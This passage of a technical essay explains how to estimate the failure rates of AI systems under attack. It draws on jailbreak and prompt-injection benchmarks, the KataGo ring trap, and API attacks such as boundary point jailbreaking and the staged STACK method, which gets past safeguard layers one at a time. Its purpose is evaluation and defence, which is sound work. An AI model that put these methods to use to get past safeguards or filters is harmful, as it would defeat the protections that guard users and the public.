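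They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. A failure occurred when the model's top prediction was a chosen token, given random text of a specified kind, such as English words or fragments of Python code. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and measured the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so simply counting failures would almost always have found none.

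One approach, *importance sampling*, deliberately makes the failure more common in testing and then corrects for the change. Suppose the bad header appears on one ordinary invoice in 100,000, but an evaluator puts it on half the test invoices, and that half fails. The evaluator weights each failure by the ratio of the header's ordinary frequency to its test frequency, 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The weighted average over all the test invoices is 0.5 × 0.00002 = 0.00001, which is the failure rate on ordinary invoices.

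The evaluator has to search for the inputs to favour, which is the same search an attacker has to do. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find promising inputs and adapted one of their two search methods from a published jailbreaking algorithm. An evaluator who succeeds this way learns the failure's natural rate and also has examples of inputs that cause it.

*Activation extrapolation* avoids the search. The evaluator records the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) for many ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated failure probability is the share of these that would produce the failure. The method works only to the extent that the two parts are independent, which a lack of correlation does not guarantee.

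Importance sampling gave the better estimates in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and both approaches beat simple counting. But Wu and Hilton also describe a case where any method that has to find a failing input would fail. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but we can still estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random. A tiny failure rate on ordinary inputs would then also mean a tiny risk from attackers, because they could not find the input either. The estimate alone is not enough to distinguish this case from the invoice checker, where an attacker needs only one lucky discovery.

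*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that both approaches become unreliable for the rarest events. Importance sampling often fails to find any triggering input and returns an estimate of zero, while activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability. Wu and Hilton had corrected zero estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but nobody would know those probabilities in a real deployment.

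Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one in ten sets of activations passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on through nine thresholds, the estimated probability is one in a billion. The method was often more accurate than activation extrapolation when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation could score better because its errors were on the high side. People making a safety case have reason to prefer overestimates, since an underestimate hides a real failure. All of these methods have so far produced estimates only for small models and single tokens, so they cannot yet supply the baseline for a commercial chatbot.

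### From random noise to the nearest error

An image classifier's failure rate under random noise can indicate how small a deliberate change could be and still cause an error. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value and measure the share μ of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong.

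The calculation is simplest when the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier. Let d be the distance from the clean image to the boundary. Noise pushes the image in every direction at once, but only the push straight towards the boundary matters. That push follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the classifier errs when it exceeds d. So μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and

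d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(0.001) = −3.09, so the nearest error is 3.09σ away. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical length of the noise is σ√150,528, or about 388σ. The nearest error is therefore less than 1% as far away as a typical noisy copy. Random noise is spread over all directions, so little of it points towards the nearest error, while an attacker can make the whole change in that direction.

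| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | As a share of typical noise length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 0.33% |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.60% |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 0.80% |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 1.2% |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ | 1.5% |

Cutting the random error rate a millionfold, from 0.1% to one in a billion, less than doubles the size of the change an attacker needs.

Real classifiers do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the nearest errors that a gradient search could find. For most images they tested, the two distances were close. For one photograph with a 0.1% error rate at σ = 0.08, the formula predicted that the nearest error would be at a distance of 0.246. A search for the same wrong label that the noise had produced found an error at 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the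 predicted distance. The formula therefore gives only a rough estimate, and an attacker may find a much closer error.

A related theorem holds for boundaries of any shape. If the error rate in noise is 0.1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 3.09σ of an error. Making noisy images robust therefore requires lowering the error rate in noise, but that is not enough, because errors can be closer when the boundary is not flat. The noise test is still an easy way to check a defence. Ford and colleagues found that several published defences, which had only made gradients useless to attackers, did not improve accuracy in noise either.

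Ordinary use differs from noise, however, and errors on clean images may have little to do with the errors attackers find. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built an artificial image-sorting task with a known true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people also found hard. Attacks found errors almost everywhere, often on easy images. Restricting the attacker to images that belonged to the task reduced the number of adversarial errors by 90%, and training with random noise had a similar effect. This fits with Ford and colleagues' result, since the model's behaviour in noise, just outside ordinary use, is what matters to this attacker.

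The formula also requires a distance between inputs and a natural way to add noise, and text has neither. If a system's inputs are words or game moves, the evaluator has to search for the failure instead.

### The attack on KataGo

The Go program KataGo shows how much the results of a deliberate search for failures can differ from the failure rate on ordinary inputs. Many amateurs and professionals have played against it and used it to analyse games since its release in 2019. Wang and colleagues found weaknesses in it that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited before.

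Games against humans could have supported only a modest statistical claim anyway. ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that KataGo surpassed, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. By the rule of three, that record puts an upper bound of about 15% on its chance of losing to similar players. More such games would have tightened the bound, but they still wouldn't have included an opponent that played like Wang and colleagues' program.

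They trained that program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position and see the probabilities the network assigned to possible moves. On the access ladder, that is closest to an extended API with output scores and no limit on queries.

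The first attack took 20 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Once KataGo followed a simple rule about when to pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

Wang and colleagues attacked the patched program again, this time spending about 2,200 processor-days, and found the ring-shaped trap. The win rate depended on how many positions KataGo searched before each move:

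| KataGo's search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None, with the passing rule | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 positions, with the passing rule | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 4,096 positions, original program | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million positions, original program | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million positions, original program | 72% of 50 games |

At the last setting, a move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

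Using the attack took much less access than finding it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the trap by hand. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a head start of nine stones. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games in one series without computer help during play. Other people then used the trap against several other leading Go programs. Wang and colleagues' trained attacker, run unchanged, won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An evaluator who had tested only that attacker on Leela Zero would have greatly underestimated what a person who understood the trap could do.

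Ordinary strong play gives very different results. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost one game to KataGo and won the next two (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). In the second game he had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). He also had five hours to think in each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. The versions and settings of KataGo differ from those Pelrine faced, but the contrast is still large. An amateur who knew the trap could give KataGo a head start and still win, while the best player in the world needed a head start himself.

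### How the later defences fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions in which the trap was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against one version that searched only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for about 1,150 more processor-days, after which it won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions a move.

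Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two defences of their own. In one, they trained KataGo for nine rounds, with attacker and defender taking turns to improve. In the other, they replaced its neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type of network caused the weakness.

| Defence | Win rate of earlier attackers | Win rate of newly trained attackers |
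|---|---|---|
| Training on trap positions | 0% | Up to 92%; 56% at 65,536 positions a move |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 81% at 512 positions a move; 42% at 65,536, by a different attacker |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 positions a move | 78% at 65,536 positions a move |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. But against the December 2023 version, one attacker found an unrelated way to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games at 512 positions a move.

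The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence at 512 positions a move won only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. At 4,096, the defended program was therefore safer against an attacker with little enough computing power. The attacks still took less computing power than the programs they beat. The one that restored a 92% win rate used 8% of the computing power that went into the defence.

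Defending against a fixed attack took relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. A developer who patches a known attack and then retests with it can therefore expect a failure rate near zero, even if a newly trained attacker would still win most of its games.

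## How to estimate failure for an attacker with only a chat window

An attacker with only a chat window can read replies and send new messages. They can retry the same request, think up new approaches or copy tricks other people have published, until they run out of time or the provider closes their account. Retrying is the easiest of these to quantify.

### Retries against unequal targets

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

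1 − (1 − p)^N

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work through the case of p = 1%. The chance of at least one success reaches about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400, although each attempt still has only a 1% chance of succeeding.

An evaluator who tries each target once and uses the formula to calculate the success rate for more attempts can be far off. (A target is one thing the attacker wants, such as an answer to a particular harmful request.) Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is an example. The security firm Gray Swan tested the model with strong prompt injections, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as ASR@N, the share of targets on which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

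| Attempts | Measured ASR@N | Retry formula with p = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Prompt injections often arrive as planted text rather than through a chat window, but the arithmetic of retries is the same.

One likely reason for the gap is that some targets are harder than others. Suppose attempts succeed 9.4% of the time on half the targets and never on the rest. The average is still 4.7%, but ASR@100 cannot exceed 50%. Any such variation in difficulty lowers the curve, because extra attempts on an easy target are mostly wasted. As long as the attempts on each target are independent, putting the average success rate into the retry formula gives an upper limit on ASR@N.

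Some requests can be far more likely than others to get past a defence. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests to the open model Gemma-2-9B. A separate classifier that screens requests stopped 95.6% of attempts, and having the model assess each request before answering stopped 99.8%. If all requests were equally hard, at least one attempt would have succeeded on about 99 requests with the classifier and about 18 with self-assessment. The actual counts were 10 and 12. The classifier let through far more attempts, but on only a few requests, so the success rate for single attempts ranked the two defences in the wrong order for an attacker who retries.

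The other likely reason is that attempts are not independent. People tend to try their best ideas first, and their later ideas often resemble failed ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found this pattern with an automated attack that revises its prompts in a branching search. Of the attack's 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third. The counts alone can't distinguish this explanation from targets that vary in difficulty, which would produce the same pattern because the attack would succeed on the easy ones first.

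For the Opus 4.5 benchmark, Gray Swan started with a large pool of attacks written by expert testers and selected those that had worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes how the company tested the model, warns that attackers with time to work on a specific weakness will probably do better. Anthropic therefore also used an attacker that learns from its failures. VentureBeat reports a similar test of the next model, Opus 4.6.

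| Test, without extra safeguards | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | Retry formula at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding, with extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding, standard | 29.9% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, with extended thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% | 100% |

Even this attacker stayed well below the formula. Still, someone who saw only the 0.3% could badly underestimate what 200 attempts achieve.

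These tests also appear to cover few targets. In the computer-use test, every 200-attempt result that Anthropic gives for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests 14 scenarios. No attack on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded in any of them within 200 attempts. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed is still about 19%.

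More recent models do better on a different Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%, whereas the retry formula would give 38% within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, this supports an upper bound of about 2.3% on the attack success rate in similar scenarios facing the same attacks.

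### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a spread of success rates. Each harmful request has its own rate θ, which stays the same from attempt to attempt. Across requests, the rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

density of θ ∝ θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

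The average rate is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the distribution piles up near zero, so many requests almost never succeed. ASR@N follows in three steps:

1. For a request with success rate θ, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)^N.
2. Averaging this over the distribution means multiplying the density by (1 − θ)^N, which has the same effect as changing β to β + N. The average is therefore a ratio of two normalising constants:

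   1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

   Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.
3. For large N, Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α). This gives a *power law*, in which the share of requests that survive shrinks as a fixed power of N:

   ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

In this model, after j failures on a request, the chance that the next attempt works is α/(α + β + j). The chance falls as j rises because each failure is evidence that the request is hard. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the chance is 9.1% on the first attempt, 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after 100.

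| Attempts | Beta model, α = 0.4 and β = 4 | Every request at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | almost 100% |

At large N, ten times as many attempts reduce the surviving share to about 40% of what it was, since 10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.4.

To make a forecast, an evaluator tries each request n times, finds the α and β that make the results most likely, and scales up the measured rate:

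ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the example, 26.4% of requests survive 100 attempts, so the forecast for 1,000 is 1 − 0.264 × 0.1^0.4, or about 89%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A baseline method that put each request's measured success rate into the retry formula had an average error of 12.04 points. If a request had no successes in 100 attempts, the baseline predicted that it would never succeed. Some of those requests had true success rates of perhaps one in 500 and succeeded before the thousandth attempt. The baseline therefore tends to underestimate ASR@1000, whereas putting the overall average into the formula overestimates it.

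The worst of the 12 forecasts was about six points too low. Feng and colleagues also ran the calculation backwards to find how many attempts an attacker needs. In one case they predicted that an attacker would need 466 attempts per request to succeed on 95% of requests, and the actual number was 484.

The tests also showed that the best attack for one attempt may not be the best for many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters and capitals at first succeeded less often than one that adds trained strings of text. It was ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and by the thousandth it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other attack.

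The fitted α and β describe one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and may not apply to another. The main test also extrapolated only tenfold.

The Beta model doesn't fit the published Opus 4.5 results well. A Beta curve that matches them at one and ten attempts gives 85% at 100, but Gray Swan measured 63%. One that matches at one and 100 attempts gives 27.5% at ten, but the measured figure is 33.6%. A cruder model comes closer. It assumes that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of targets and no chance against the rest, which gives 4.7%, 34% and 63% at one, ten and 100 attempts.

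The choice between these two models matters to someone planning for 1,000 attempts, because the crude model stays at 63% while the Beta curve fitted at one and 100 attempts rises to 84%. A plateau would not prove that the remaining targets are safe, since the attacker may have run out of useful attacks in the pool.

### Other shapes for the curve

Two other groups dispute the fixed power law. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tried each of 400 harmful requests up to 10,000 times on small open models. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, whereas the Beta model has it settle at a constant α. Biroli proposes a model in which the logarithms of the success rates roughly follow a bell curve, which implies fewer nearly immune requests than a Beta distribution does.

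Biroli fitted both models to 100 attempts per request and extrapolated to 10,000. On two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, Biroli's estimate of the surviving share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model's was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. If the exponent keeps rising, a forecast that holds it fixed will be too low for a persistent attacker.

The tests are limited evidence about chat users because most of them added random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which a chat user can't do. A smaller test with altered characters did support the same structure. Biroli also says the model does not describe attacks that revise each prompt in response to the last reply.

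Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a different departure from the power law. They ask how safe the very safest requests are. If some requests have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, the surviving share falls as a power of N. A strong attack may instead raise every request's success rate above some minimum. The survivors then disappear much faster:

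share surviving ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Here ν depends on how many requests are almost as safe as the safest one, and μ depends on the minimum success rate. If 1% of attempts succeed on even the safest request, at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, of requests will still be unbroken after 1,000 attempts each.

Halder and colleagues saw this faster, exponential decline when they added specially optimised text to requests sent to the small model Llama-3.2-3B. A stronger OpenAI model still followed the power law under attack.

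Biroli argues that an exponential decline can also result from testing too few requests. Any finite list has a hardest request. Once the attack has succeeded on all the others, the curve depends on that one alone, and the chance that the attack keeps failing on a single request falls exponentially. When Biroli reran the analysis on random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential part began later as the subsets grew, as this explanation predicts. But Biroli did not test the optimised text that Halder and colleagues used, so strong attacks may still produce a real exponential decline.

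Most of this disagreement concerns more attempts than a person is likely to type. On one of Biroli's two models, the rival forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and on the other they separated within a few hundred. An evaluator who expects a chat user to make 50 attempts can avoid extrapolation by making at least 50 attempts per request. If M attempts on a request produced k successes, the chance that a random N of them include at least one success is exactly

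1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. Averaging this over the requests gives ASR@N for any N up to M, without assuming any particular spread of difficulty.

### Mistaken successes and duplicate attempts

No curve can correct for a judge that miscounts. Evaluators usually have another model decide whether each reply is a success. If the judge wrongly marks a share f of harmless replies as successes, and its errors are independent, then a system that never fails will appear to have

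ASR@N = 1 − (1 − f)^N

With f = 1%, this comes to 39.5% after 50 attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate, and 63% after 100. The 63% happens to match the Opus 4.5 result. But with the same judge, the figure after ten attempts would be only about 10%, so this kind of error could not have produced the whole Opus 4.5 curve.

Nguyen and colleagues also showed how much the choice of judge matters. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, unaltered, 100 times each. A single attempt at each request had scored 0% with all three of their judges. The best of 100 attempts scored as follows:

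| Judge | Requests counted as successes |
|---|---|
| A search for common refusal phrases | 100% |
| A trained classifier | 80% |
| A model scoring how specific and convincing the reply was | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

Some of the replies that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. Even so, the two lowest figures suggest that repeating the requests without a jailbreak drew harmful answers to many of them. An evaluator who attributes an ASR@100 to a jailbreak should therefore also send the plain request 100 times.

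Judges also miss harmful replies. In Biroli's study, people who checked a sample of 500 replies agreed with 14% of one judge's harmful verdicts and 79% of the other's. They also found that 3% of the replies both judges had passed were harmful. Because the judges passed the great majority of replies, they probably missed more harmful ones than they caught.

An automated judge may also give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had their judges score the results ten times and counted only unanimous verdicts. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The difference disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judges' settings.

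However, requiring unanimity can hide failures. A judge that detects a harmful reply 90% of the time will detect it in all ten runs only 35% of the time. A well-defended system produces few flagged replies, so a person can read all of them and a random sample of the rest.

Another error is counting one attempt many times. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their own attacks had sent an identical prompt each time to a model set to give its most likely answer. The hundred replies differed only because of small irregularities in the computation, so they were in effect a single attempt. The researchers then made the model's answers vary randomly and repeated the whole experiment.

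They recommend a simple check: divide the typical number of distinct replies per request by the number of attempts. In their corrected tests, the result was between 0.97 and 1. Evaluators should look more closely at a low value, but it does not always mean a fault, since a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

For real chat users too, resending an identical prompt helps only if something in the system varies. A model that screens requests as part of writing its answer may produce a different result the next time. But if a separate filter with no randomness blocks a prompt once, it will block that prompt every time, so the attacker has to change the wording.

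### Hours of human effort

The number of attempts is a poor measure of an attacker's ingenuity, because one carefully planned conversation can achieve more than a thousand random spelling changes. Several organisations therefore measure how long skilled people take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

Anthropic has run large tests of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. In the first test, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to jailbreak a prototype. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. VentureBeat reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, despite a $15,000 reward.

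In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was borderline universal, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

A newer version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers has held up better. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts produced one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Testers probably scripted some of the attempts, since the average rate was almost two a minute.

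The rule of three is unreliable here because it assumes that every hour has an equal and independent chance of success. Under that assumption, no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours would mean a rate below about one per 570 hours. But people build on what they learned the day before, and some are much better at this than others. In the first test, participants spent an average of about 16 hours each, so the test might have missed a specialist who needed 60 hours of uninterrupted work.

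The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses small teams of specialists instead, and they have had more success. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The report compares two systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. Jailbreaking the earlier one took an expert ten minutes, using a public weakness. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

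That improvement covers only part of what a system can do wrong. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team (its group of simulated attackers) says that jailbreaking the same model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. An estimate based on the best-defended subject would greatly underestimate the probability of failure on the others.

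More recently, The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. GPT-5.6 was released in July 2026. According to Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks for it in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours.

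The hours AISI's testers needed don't carry over to an ordinary chat user, because the testers had extensive grey-box access to GPT-5.6. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors, use versions of the model with some protections removed, and switch off certain safeguards and enforcement during testing. Chat users see only a refusal, without the monitor reasoning that would show a tester what to change next. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did.

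The hours are still useful as evidence about skilled attackers and for comparing systems tested under the same conditions. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures resistance in dollars instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000.

### Bans, rate limits and shared jailbreaks

A provider can limit N by closing accounts, much as the clerk in the invoice example limits how many invoices a fraudster can send. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a chance b of getting the account banned, someone who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

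p / [p + (1 − p) × b]

With p = 1% and b = 5%, the chance of success is about 17%. But a user who can open ten accounts, each with that same chance, succeeds about 84% of the time. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get another account and how quickly the provider notices misuse.

A ban also helps when targets differ in difficulty, because it prevents the later attempts needed to break the harder ones. In the Beta example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, a firm limit of 20 attempts per request keeps ASR@N to 52%, compared with 89% at 1,000 attempts.

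Rate limits mainly slow the attacker down. Under a limit of 40 messages a day, 1,000 attempts take 25 days. The delay may be enough to deter someone who is merely curious, but not someone who has been planning a crime for months. It also gives the provider more time to notice the account.

Testing with enforcement switched off measures neither effect. To account for them, an evaluator could run the same attacks from ordinary accounts and record when each account is closed. Alternatively, the provider's staff could replay recorded attacks through the monitoring system and estimate b from the results.

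Published jailbreaks weaken all of these limits, because someone who copies a working jailbreak may need only one attempt. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge held more than 300,000 chats, and only one team won with a fully universal jailbreak. If that team had posted its method online, banning the team would not have stopped others from using it. AISI's ten-minute result shows how quickly a public attack can work, at least for an expert.

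A provider can respond by fixing published jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the company's continuing reward scheme, which includes a channel for reporting jailbreaks already in circulation. The estimate then depends on how often a working published jailbreak is available. Suppose one is available on 20% of days and copying it works 90% of the time. On other days the user has to search alone, with the 17% chance of success calculated above. The chance of success on a random day is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.17, or about 32%, almost twice the figure for someone working alone.

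## How to estimate failure for an attacker with automated API access

An attacker with API access can make far more attempts than a chat user, because a program sends the messages. The program can also control parts of the input that a chat window doesn't expose, and it can use each reply to choose what to send next. An evaluator who starts from a chat user's results and only raises the number of attempts leaves out these last two advantages.

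### Volume and control of the input

Large numbers of attempts cost little. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 3.6 cents, and 10,000 attempts cost $360. Someone typing two messages a minute would need 83 hours to send them. A program with 50 connections, each waiting 30 seconds for a reply, would need less than two hours if the provider's rate limits allowed it.

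Many APIs keep no record of a conversation between calls, so the attacker's program sends the whole conversation each time. The attacker can edit the conversation before sending it, for example by deleting a refusal and continuing from an earlier point. Some services also let the attacker write the system prompt and describe the tools the model can use.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test with an automated attacker. An attacking model gets 400 calls to obtain help with a hacking task. It can see when the safeguards block a request, then go back to an earlier point and try another approach. An automatic check determines whether the resulting attack works in a test environment. By this measure, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as its predecessor, Fable 5.

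API users may also face weaker safeguards than chat users. In the same system card, Fable 5.1 gave unsafe answers to 5.33% of harmful requests sent through the API without a system prompt. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, the rate was 0.47%. Anthropic graded the answers strictly, and both tests left out the extra filters that run in production. Even so, an estimate based only on the chat product would have understated the API rate by a factor of about 11.

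### What the replies reveal

Feedback can help an attacker more than extra attempts. A combination lock with ten wheels of four positions each has 4^10, or about a million, combinations. If the lock shows only whether it has opened, finding the combination takes about half a million tries on average. If it also showed how many wheels were right, a person could turn one wheel at a time and open it in at most 31 tries.

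Output scores are the closest equivalent to that display. Few attackers get feedback as clear as the lock's, because the parts of a prompt affect one another, but even noisy scores can guide a search.

Text-only replies reveal less than output scores, but often enough to guide an attacker's next attempt. A reply may show that the model misunderstood the request, answered part of it, or objected to one detail. Nasr and colleagues had a separate model read such replies and rate each attempt from 1 to 10. They found that the probabilities of particular words didn't help in this search, although they used such probabilities in other attacks. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an attacker with output scores will always prefer them to the text.

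The least informative reply is a bare signal that the system blocked or allowed the query. Nasr and colleagues warn that relying only on success or failure essentially turns the search into random guessing. How much an attacker learns from such a signal depends on how predictable it is. If a filter allows a query with probability p, the answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

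This comes to one bit when p is one half, but only about 0.00002 bits when p is one in a million. An attacker who keeps sending queries that the filter is almost certain to block learns almost nothing from them.

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at AISI showed in 2026 that an attacker can avoid this problem. Their method, *boundary point jailbreaking*, concentrates on queries near the line between blocked and allowed, where a small improvement in the attack is most likely to change whether the filter blocks the query. Using only that blocked-or-allowed result, it produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that had held up well against human testers, and also got past the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5.

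An automated search sets off the filter many times before it succeeds, which gives the provider a chance to notice. Suppose a search needs 100,000 blocked queries and the provider closes any account after 50 blocked queries. The attacker would then need 2,000 accounts. An evaluator who tests with enforcement switched off would record a success and miss the attacker's main obstacle. For this attacker, the chance of being caught may affect the estimate more than the filter's strength on any single query.

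Attackers can also learn which safeguard stopped them. Suppose a system has an input filter, a trained model and an output filter, and one trick in 1,000 gets past each. If the three are independent and the attacker sees only the final result, finding a combination that gets past all three takes about a billion tries. If the attacker can tell which layer stopped each attempt, they can solve the layers one at a time, in about 3,000 tries.

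McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues used this approach in a staged attack called STACK, which develops an attack on each layer in turn. Earlier attacks had a 0% success rate against the researchers' best-defended system on a set of requests related to catastrophic misuse. STACK succeeded on 71% of the requests when the researchers could query the system, and on 33% when they developed the attack on a different system and used it without querying the target. Withholding the target's replies would therefore have cut the success rate by more than half, but still left a third of the requests exposed.

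Commercial systems differ in how much they reveal about their layers. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent plain harmful requests to four leading models through their APIs. Claude Fable 5's API rejected all of them before the model wrote anything. The API for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected fewer than 3% of the chemistry requests this way and left the model to refuse the rest, so an attacker could tell the two kinds of refusal apart.

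### Fixed attacks and searches

A *static* attack stays the same whatever the target does, while an *adaptive* attack changes based on the target's design or replies. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break most of the 12 published defences they tested.

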